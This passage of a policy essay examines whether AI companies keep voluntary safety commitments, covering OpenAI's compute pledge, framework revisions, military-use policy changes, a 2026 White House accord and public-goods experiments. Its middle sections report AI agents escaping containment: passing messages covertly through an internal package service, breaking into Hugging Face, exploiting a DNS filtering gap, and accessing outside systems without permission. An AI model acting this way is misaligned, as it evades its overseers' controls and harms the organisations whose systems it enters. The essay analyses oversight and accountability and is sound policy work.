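Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to about six people who knew its work. The team drew on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, which gave it far less. When it asked for spare chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. A later New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarizes, put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

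OpenAI had never explained how to count the 20%. One source told Kahn that the team didn't know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If the New Yorker's figure is right and refers to the same total, the team got at most a tenth of what it was owed on the first reading and at most two fifths on the second. On the third it was on schedule, and nobody could have ruled that reading out before the fourth year. But OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, before it could receive the rest.

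The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it applied only to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Keeping it should have become easier every year. If the company's total grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total.

Kahn's sources disagreed about whether the promise decayed or failed from the start. Five said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the team, had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work. The five sources thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said that the team had faced the shortage from the beginning. Both accounts may be partly true, since the shortage could have existed from the start and worsened without Sutskever.

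Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and his co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned the same week. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research.

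OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in a public post and said that safety work should focus on rigorous testing of the models under development. That view of safety research is defensible, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%.

Outsiders could not check this pledge because only employees could see how OpenAI allocated its chips, and employees had strong reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about that provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their shares. The public learned of the failure only after the team had collapsed.

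### Three years of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The company was open that the framework might change, calling it "a living document" in a progress report before the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025). It replaced the framework two months later.

Under the first version, OpenAI rated every model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. The second version, from April 2025, kept only the high and critical levels. Under it, OpenAI rates what a model can do, then judges whether the safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk.

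| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Rating after safeguards is medium or lower | For a High model, safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Condition for further development | Rating after safeguards is high or lower | For a Critical model, safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk during development |
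| Exception for rivals' conduct | None | Yes |
| Final decision | Executives, whom the board can overrule | Executives, with oversight by a board committee |

The older condition for release was easier to check, because a company that had rated its model "high" after safeguards could not release it without contradicting itself in print. The newer one requires the company only to minimize a risk sufficiently, and the company decides what is sufficient. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its recommendations.

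The competitor clause is stricter than the one Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must also say publicly that it is lowering them, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 clause applied even if a rival was only "on track" to pass a threshold. OpenAI did not use its clause when it announced in August 2026 that one of its models might be Critical, though several competitors had powerful models by then.

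OpenAI's handling of persuasion is a small test of what enforcement does. In 2025, the company removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked under its voluntary framework and planned to deal with it through its rules for users and for model behavior. In 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. That document includes a similar risk, harmful manipulation, among those the company assesses. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to address manipulation.

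The split between the two documents also has a drawback. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The company can argue that those extra practices are voluntary and drop them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation concerned safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers never intended. OpenAI responded that the April 2025 framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

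OpenAI told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. OpenAI therefore wrote the rule, interpreted it and made the assessment that put its model outside it. Its interpretation may still be correct, since a drafter can easily leave out an "and" when writing several conditions into one table.

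Even without a court ruling, the accusation went further than the dispute over the 20%. The Midas Project could support its claim with a published sentence and a published test result, and OpenAI had to answer in public within days. The Superalignment team's supporters had only anonymous accounts of a budget that outsiders could not see.

### How the military bans fell

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned customers from using its models for "military and warfare". On 10 January the company published a shorter policy without those words, which it described as clearer. The Intercept reported the omission two days later. OpenAI still banned the use of its models to develop or use weapons. It said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

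That explanation would have justified an exception for cybersecurity, but OpenAI removed the whole ban. Its military work soon went beyond cybersecurity. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms maker, to improve systems that detect and bring down drones. In June 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

Three of its competitors relaxed similar rules within about a year:

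| Company | Earlier rule | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No military or warfare uses | Deleted the ban, kept one on weapons | 10 January 2024 |
| Anthropic | General usage rules, with no exceptions for governments | Let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, kept its ban on weapons | June 2024 |
| Meta | No military, warfare or espionage uses of its Llama models | Exempted US national security agencies and their contractors | 4 November 2024 |
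| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Deleted the list of uses it would not pursue | 4 February 2025 |

Google's promise was the oldest of these. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons. It kept the ban for more than six years, then removed it thirteen months after OpenAI's change.

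The order of events fits the idea that each reversal made the next one easier. A company that drops a ban alone stands out, and its staff and customers can point to rivals that have kept theirs. By February 2025, Google's employees could no longer point to OpenAI or Meta. Some objected, but not on the scale of the 2018 revolt. If reputational pressure had kept the ban in place, that pressure was much weaker by then.

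A good competing explanation is that all four companies faced the same pressures at once. The war in Ukraine had changed how many engineers felt about weapons, the Pentagon had begun to spend heavily on AI, and Washington increasingly saw AI as a contest with China. Meta announced its exemption three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model. Google cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. None of the companies said it changed its policy because a rival had, though a company would be unlikely to admit that.

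The two explanations are hard to separate because the evidence covers only four companies over thirteen months. Precedent probably helped most at Google, which had the most to lose from moving first. It explains less at Anthropic, whose exception was narrow, and at Meta, where the news from China was enough on its own.

A later case suggests that such promises don't always give way one after another. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two remaining limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the same night OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement respected similar limits, but critics doubted this.

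All this happened three days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The company gave up that voluntary commitment but kept another, and it faced a considerable penalty for keeping the second because the government, the one party with real power to punish, wanted it gone. Discussions of voluntary commitments usually assume that a state would enforce them if it took an interest, but here the government pressed a company to abandon one.

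### The halt of the summer of 2026

OpenAI's best claim to have kept a safety promise comes from 2026, when it twice stopped some of its most valuable work, both times after containment failures.

The first began in July, when OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them offline during a cybersecurity evaluation. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for distributing software packages. They reached the internet through the same service and broke into Hugging Face.

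Immediately afterwards, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restarted the work piece by piece. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did many experiments with Astra.

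Before July, the company had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all such runs with its stronger models. If an alert pointed to a serious breach, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Fortune (2026) also reported this rule.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This differs from the 2023 promise because the 20% is measured against much less than the company's total computing power, and it goes to monitoring current models, not to research on controlling future ones. Still, OpenAI found substantial computing power for safety within weeks of a public disaster, after a team with a written promise had spent months asking for it.

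Altman presented the pause as keeping a promise. "We always said we would take action" if abilities outran safety, he wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, the former board member who had warned senators about fragile internal guardrails, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more of the company's researchers would have left without it. Several senior safety staff had already left, including the head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, the threat of resignations gave OpenAI some of the incentive that a penalty would have.

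### The halt of September 2026

On 20 September an agent in a training run was supposed to answer research questions from a stored copy of the web. Instead, it used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

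OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule a month earlier. The staff broke that rule unless they spent most of those hours convinced that the alert was false. The new system's detection worked as promised, but its procedure for stopping an expensive run did not.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then decided to halt all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the reason: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company said it would resume after confirming the repair and attacking its own system to look for other gaps. It also decided to start a fresh run instead of continuing to train the model that had escaped.

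The news became public on the same weekend as reports of other incidents from the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes agents that had used developer keys to collect government data, and others that had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being told to. These incidents added to the pressure, but OpenAI attributes the halt in its own report to the escape of 20 September. The company later said the halt lasted from 20 September to 1 October, though it announced the wider stop only around 25 September.

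OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October and said it had tightened security and barred internet access during training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 18 November it described the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarizes them in detail.

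A model at OpenAI now goes through research, use by the company's own staff, and public release, and it must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Frontier training runs offline, behind three layers of isolation, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A central system called Control Room can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It addresses the failure of 20 September by acting on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher having built a working off switch.

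These measures are specific and demanding, and a figure like 35 seconds can be tested, but OpenAI does the testing itself. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders have had more access after accidents than before them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own reports on the July incident.

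### Did any written promise require the halts?

OpenAI stopped work in July in response to a break-in. The company had not classified the model mainly responsible as Critical, so the framework's rule on development did not clearly apply.

The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards while developing a Critical model, and to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI restricted work on Astra when the model was only possibly Critical. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had rated a model Critical. Some training continued because it had met the new security standard. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether the standard was adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself. Still, this is the clearest case of OpenAI reaching one of its written thresholds and doing roughly what it had said it would, at some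 expense.

The September halt went beyond anything OpenAI had clearly promised. OpenAI's safety case had rested on a false assumption, but no published rule required the company to stop every frontier run when that happened. It proposed such a rule only on 28 September, during the halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

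In August OpenAI had also said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Like Anthropic, OpenAI was changing its rules just as a model reached the level they had been written for. The direction seems different, though, because OpenAI tightened its practice first and promised a text that "extends beyond" the current one, whereas Anthropic removed a duty. Until the new framework appears, nobody can tell whether it will keep the rule on halting development at the Critical level.

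The halts are good evidence that a company can stop without being forced to, but weaker evidence that promises made it stop. OpenAI was facing a Senate investigation and the loss of safety staff, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, any of which might have been enough. The halts also lasted only two weeks in the summer and eleven days in September, so they are weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required it to fall a year behind.

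OpenAI now argues that restraint should not depend on one company's willingness to fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal in which Altman and Brockman wrote that pausing had put the company at a competitive disadvantage. They called for common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

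## The White House accord of September 2026

OpenAI had still not resumed training its most capable models when its president, Greg Brockman, signed a new safety pledge at the White House on 29 September 2026. Five other executives signed with him: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. President Trump signed it too. The pledge goes by two names, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump told federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence".)

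Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments. Microsoft has not stopped signing pledges. In December it signed a set of British principles for responsible AI, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

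### Four layers of checks

The accord fits on a page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four things that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, in training as well as in use, and that stop models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways";
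2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common safety standards. None of the four commitments is a promise to pause, and none sets a level of danger at which a company would have to do anything new.

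Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised them before. Anthropic had an independent trust that could demand outside reviews of its Risk Reports, and OpenAI had a board committee overseeing its safety decisions. xAI, which the Future of Life Institute had graded F that summer, probably had more to change.

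The accord has no enforcer and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By mid-October there was a task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It can question and embarrass the companies, but it has no power under the accord to punish them.

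### Hacked systems and a stalled Congress

Three of the six signers admitted over the summer that their models had got into other organizations' computers. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other systems without permission. Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had made unauthorized changes to another company's systems after a contractor misconfigured a security test (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The accord's line about models entering systems in unintended ways reads like a direct response to these incidents.

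Voters were also worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and Republicans also faced local anger over data centers.

Congress had no legislation ready. Trump opposed federal legislation, and Duball quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas of an earlier House task force and that consensus was "elusive".

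Semafor and Politico reported that Zuckerberg came up with the accord after talking to Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support for it. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The companies therefore largely wrote their own obligations, in about a week, which makes them more likely to keep the accord but also means that keeping it may not change much.

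### The testing framework that nobody has published

In August the same companies had made a different agreement, which began with an executive order of 2 June asking AI companies to give the government early access to their models. Trump had postponed an earlier version that proposed a 90-day review. The order he signed cut this to 30 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

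On 4 August the White House presented the resulting framework to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and they accepted it. The administration did not plan to publish it, so outsiders know its contents only from leaks, which don't fully agree on its scope. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, and that a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) describes a narrower scope, models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Models with downloadable weights appear to be exempt, which would leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

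Under the reported terms, a developer gives the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. The government keeps it in a high-security environment, logs who uses it, and limits access even for the company's own staff.

Critics from opposite camps disliked the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, feared a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors.

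The accord's controls apply during training, while the framework provides for government review of models that are ready to launch. Several of the summer's hacks happened while companies were testing models, including one that OpenAI never meant to release, so that review would have come too late to prevent them. The accord's controls could help in such cases. But the framework at least lets someone outside the company examine the model itself, which the accord doesn't require.

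The framework is almost useless for learning whether promises decay. Without a text, outsiders cannot tell what the companies promised in August or whether they do less of it next year. The government may notice a decline, but it has said little about what it sees.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord. Another member was to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. The task force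 did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

That week the task force's leaders also warned the companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". The task force took its first action because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026).

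On 3 December the task force met the six signers again and agreed on dates. The first two columns below follow the White House statement as Stan (2026) reports it in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The third covers what someone outside the company could check.

| Deadline | Each company's commitment | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
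| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | Whether the company says the committee met |

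The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the roadmaps must cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that by the end of December the companies must publish a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. The task force and the companies also sought to calm fears about an AI breakthrough in code-breaking, saying recent advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to current encryption.

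Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The meeting does add some, because from January a company without an auditor can no longer say it is still looking for one, as it could in November.

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so one who starts work this December could report in 2028. Their reports go to the board committee, and the accord doesn't specify whether the government or the public will see them. Each company sets its own minimum standards. The last item commits the companies only to "aim" for a meeting, so a company whose committee first meets in March could say it had kept its word.

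xAI will be the most interesting company to watch, since it missed two deadlines that carried no penalty and then met the one in California's law. The new deadlines carry no legal penalty either, though this time a task force in Washington is waiting for the answer. Its 120 days run out in mid-February, about two weeks after the last deadline.

### Dates and outside checks since 2023

The 2023 commitments had no deadlines, and Wang and colleagues had to judge 30 indicators to find out how well the companies were doing. Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, provided the company discloses this.

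But most of the dated promises are ones a company keeps once, such as forming a team, hiring an auditor or announcing a roadmap. The continuing duties, such as monitoring models throughout training and fixing what the auditors find, could decay through quiet neglect, and nobody has attached a date or a number to them. A company could meet every deadline in the table and still let its monitoring slip in 2028.

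In 2023 the companies promised to have independent experts help test their models for dangerous abilities, and in 2026 they promised to have an independent auditor assess whether their controls work. The change matters because a model can pass every test while the controls around it are broken. A good auditor might have discovered that OpenAI's automatic shutdown was going to fail in September, which no test of a model's abilities would have revealed.

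The audit provision is progress in one respect, since none of the original signers' progress updates in late 2024 contained the word "audit". But each company still chooses its auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Five of the six signers are also still committed, though only by their word, to the outside testing they promised in 2023. xAI, the sixth, did not sign the 2023 commitments, though it made similar promises at Seoul.

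### Arguments for and against self-policing

Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to regulate models directly because "they're very complex". That is an odd defense of an accord that asks outside auditors to examine how those models are controlled. If auditors can do that, government inspectors presumably could too, given enough staff. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models. Complexity is a better argument against writing detailed technical rules into a statute that Congress might not amend for a decade.

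Supporters also value speed. Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said the race with China would have a single winner. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. A voluntary agreement is quicker than a law. Zuckerberg's draft became an accord in about a week, although the companies took another nine weeks to put dates on it.

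Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into laws. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step but says it leaves questions unanswered. This may be right, but first steps like this have a poor record. The Biden administration also meant its 2023 commitments to lead to regulation, and Trump revoked the executive order that followed.

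Critics doubt that the companies will police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, pointed to the hacks and warned that the consequences would grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted regulation, an end to the race between companies, and "robust legal liability" so that developers would pay for harm that the public now bears.

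Duball noticed that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would go after misuse of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission polices deceptive business claims, so it would be the natural agency to act if a company falsely said it was keeping the accord. States can also act, as California has with its deception claim against OpenAI. A company that announced an auditor it never hired could be in more legal trouble than the accord's drafters intended.

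### An industry body or a federal law

Before they went to the White House, the signers had been discussing stronger arrangements. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were talking about a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine them or bar them from the business. It can do this because federal law requires most brokers to join. Without such a law, an AI body could test models and publish the results, but a company that disliked the results could leave.

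Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find flaws and a motive to report them, though they might also exaggerate them. Companies would also have to show unreleased products to their competitors. Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" so that the evaluators could verify whether companies were keeping their commitments.

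The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would make something like Amodei's idea compulsory by requiring frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. OpenAI backed it two weeks before signing the accord. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted AI overseen by a civilian agency whose decisions the public could see and question, rather than by the security officials who would run the August framework.

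Even mandatory outside testing may not be enough. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless someone also sets measurement standards, makes companies fix the faults testers find, and decides who is responsible for what. The accord calls for companies to fix faults but leaves each company's board to make sure they do.

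## Laboratory experiments on cooperation without punishment

Economists can test how penalties affect cooperation by having students play games for small sums of money, with penalties in some games and not in others. The White House accord can't be rerun under both conditions in this way. The usual experiment is the public goods game, in which each player decides how much to keep and how much to give to a project that pays everyone equally.

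### The game

Four players start with 20 tokens each, which they can later exchange for cash. Each decides, without consulting the others, how many to contribute. Every contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who gave nothing. A player therefore ends the round with

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions.

If each player gives either everything or nothing, these are the possible results:

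| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A player who contributes a token gets back 0.4, and so loses 0.6 whatever the others do. The group gains, because each token pays out 1.6 in total. Four selfish players would keep everything and finish with 20 each, when they could have had 32 each by contributing everything.

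Some safety promises have the same structure. If one AI company holds back a dangerous model, its rivals share the benefit of avoiding an accident, but only that company loses sales.

### Contributions with and without fines

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 Zurich students play this game for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it. Some played with punishment first. Forty stayed in the same group of four throughout, and a computer reshuffled the other 72 into new groups every round.

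In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then fine one another by assigning punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The punisher paid between one token for one point and 30 tokens for ten. Screens listed the players in random order, so nobody could build a reputation or hold a grudge against a particular person.

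A selfish player would never pay to punish a stranger, and if nobody punishes, the threat is empty. Standard theory therefore predicted that everyone would contribute nothing in both conditions. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were very different:

| | No punishment, all ten rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all ten rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
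| Same group every round | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

Without punishment, contributions in such games nearly always start fairly high and then fall sharply. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve earlier experiments in which players began by giving 40% to 60% of their tokens, and 73% gave nothing in the last round. With punishment, the Zurich groups that stayed together gave much more at the end than at the start, and 82.5% of their members gave all 20 tokens in the last round. In the reshuffled groups, contributions held steady or rose.

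Small fines can make free riding less profitable than contributing. If three players contribute everything and each spends one token to fine the free rider one point, his 44 tokens shrink by 30% to 30.8, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. Most players seem to have understood this. Among those in fixed groups who gave less than 20 tokens and were fined, 89% gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average.

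Anger probably explains why people paid to punish. In an earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) asked 33 other people to imagine meeting someone who had given 2 tokens when the rest had given 14 to 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their anger at 5.7 on average, compared with 3.8 when the rest had given only 3 to 7 tokens.

In the opening round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Groups that stayed together earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, while reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds. When players moved from the rounds with punishment to the rounds without, their contributions dropped immediately.

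### Why contributions fall

The economist James Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions recovered when an experimenter restarted the game. This would not happen if contributions had declined only because players slowly learned that they earn more by keeping their tokens.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline in contributions to a preference for contributing a bit less than others do. They had 140 Zurich students state how much they would give for each possible average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the other three group members. Their answers could determine real payments, so the students had a reason to be honest. The answers classed 55% of the students as conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and 23% as free riders, who give nothing whatever the others do. Another 12% matched others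 up to a point and then cut back, and 10% fitted no pattern.

The same students also played ten ordinary rounds in reshuffled groups, stating in each round what they expected the others to give. They gave more than their schedules implied, but still did not fully match what they expected from others. By the paper's estimates, a typical player who expected the others to give 10 tokens gave about 7.4.

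An invented example shows what such a shortfall does. Suppose that players expect the others to repeat the last round's average, and that each gives 80% of it. Starting from 10 tokens, the averages run

10, 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1, 3.3, 2.6, 2.1, 1.7, 1.3.

If players contribute an average of 10 in the first round and then match 80% of the previous round's average, the average in round *t* is 10 × 0.8^(*t*−1), which halves about every 3.1 rounds (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). If they matched 95%, the average would halve about every 13.5 rounds and still approach zero. Contributions would stay at their starting level only if players matched the full average.

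Real players' contributions declined more slowly than this kind of calculation suggests, because players changed their expectations gradually. Fischbacher and Gächter estimate that players formed each new expectation by giving a weight of 0.57 to their old one and 0.42 to what the others had just contributed. In simulations where every player fully matched what they expected from the others, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. When every player was an identical partial matcher, contributions fell almost as they had in the real sessions, even without free riders, though they levelled off near the end.

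Cooperation can break down in a group even if nobody in it is a cheat. If AI companies behave like these students, their promises could decay even if every company would gladly be careful as long as its rivals were too. New pledges may also work like Andreoni's restart. If all six signers of the 2026 accord comply on time in January 2027, that will be weak evidence of what they will do in 2029.

### Disapproval without fines

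The AI companies cannot fine one another, but they can criticize one another. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) tested whether criticism is enough to sustain cooperation in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*. They ran the same game for 30 rounds with students in Indiana and Lyon. The first and last ten rounds had no sanctions. In the middle ten, some groups could impose fines like Fehr and Gächter's, while others could only send one another points expressing disapproval, which did not change either player's earnings.

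Fines and disapproval both raised contributions, and for the first five rounds they worked about equally well. Fines then became more effective, and the gap was clear by the tenth round. Over all ten rounds, contributions averaged 11.1 tokens with fines and 9.0 with disapproval, up from 6.0 and 6.6 in the previous ten rounds. After the sanctions ended, contributions fell in all 23 groups.

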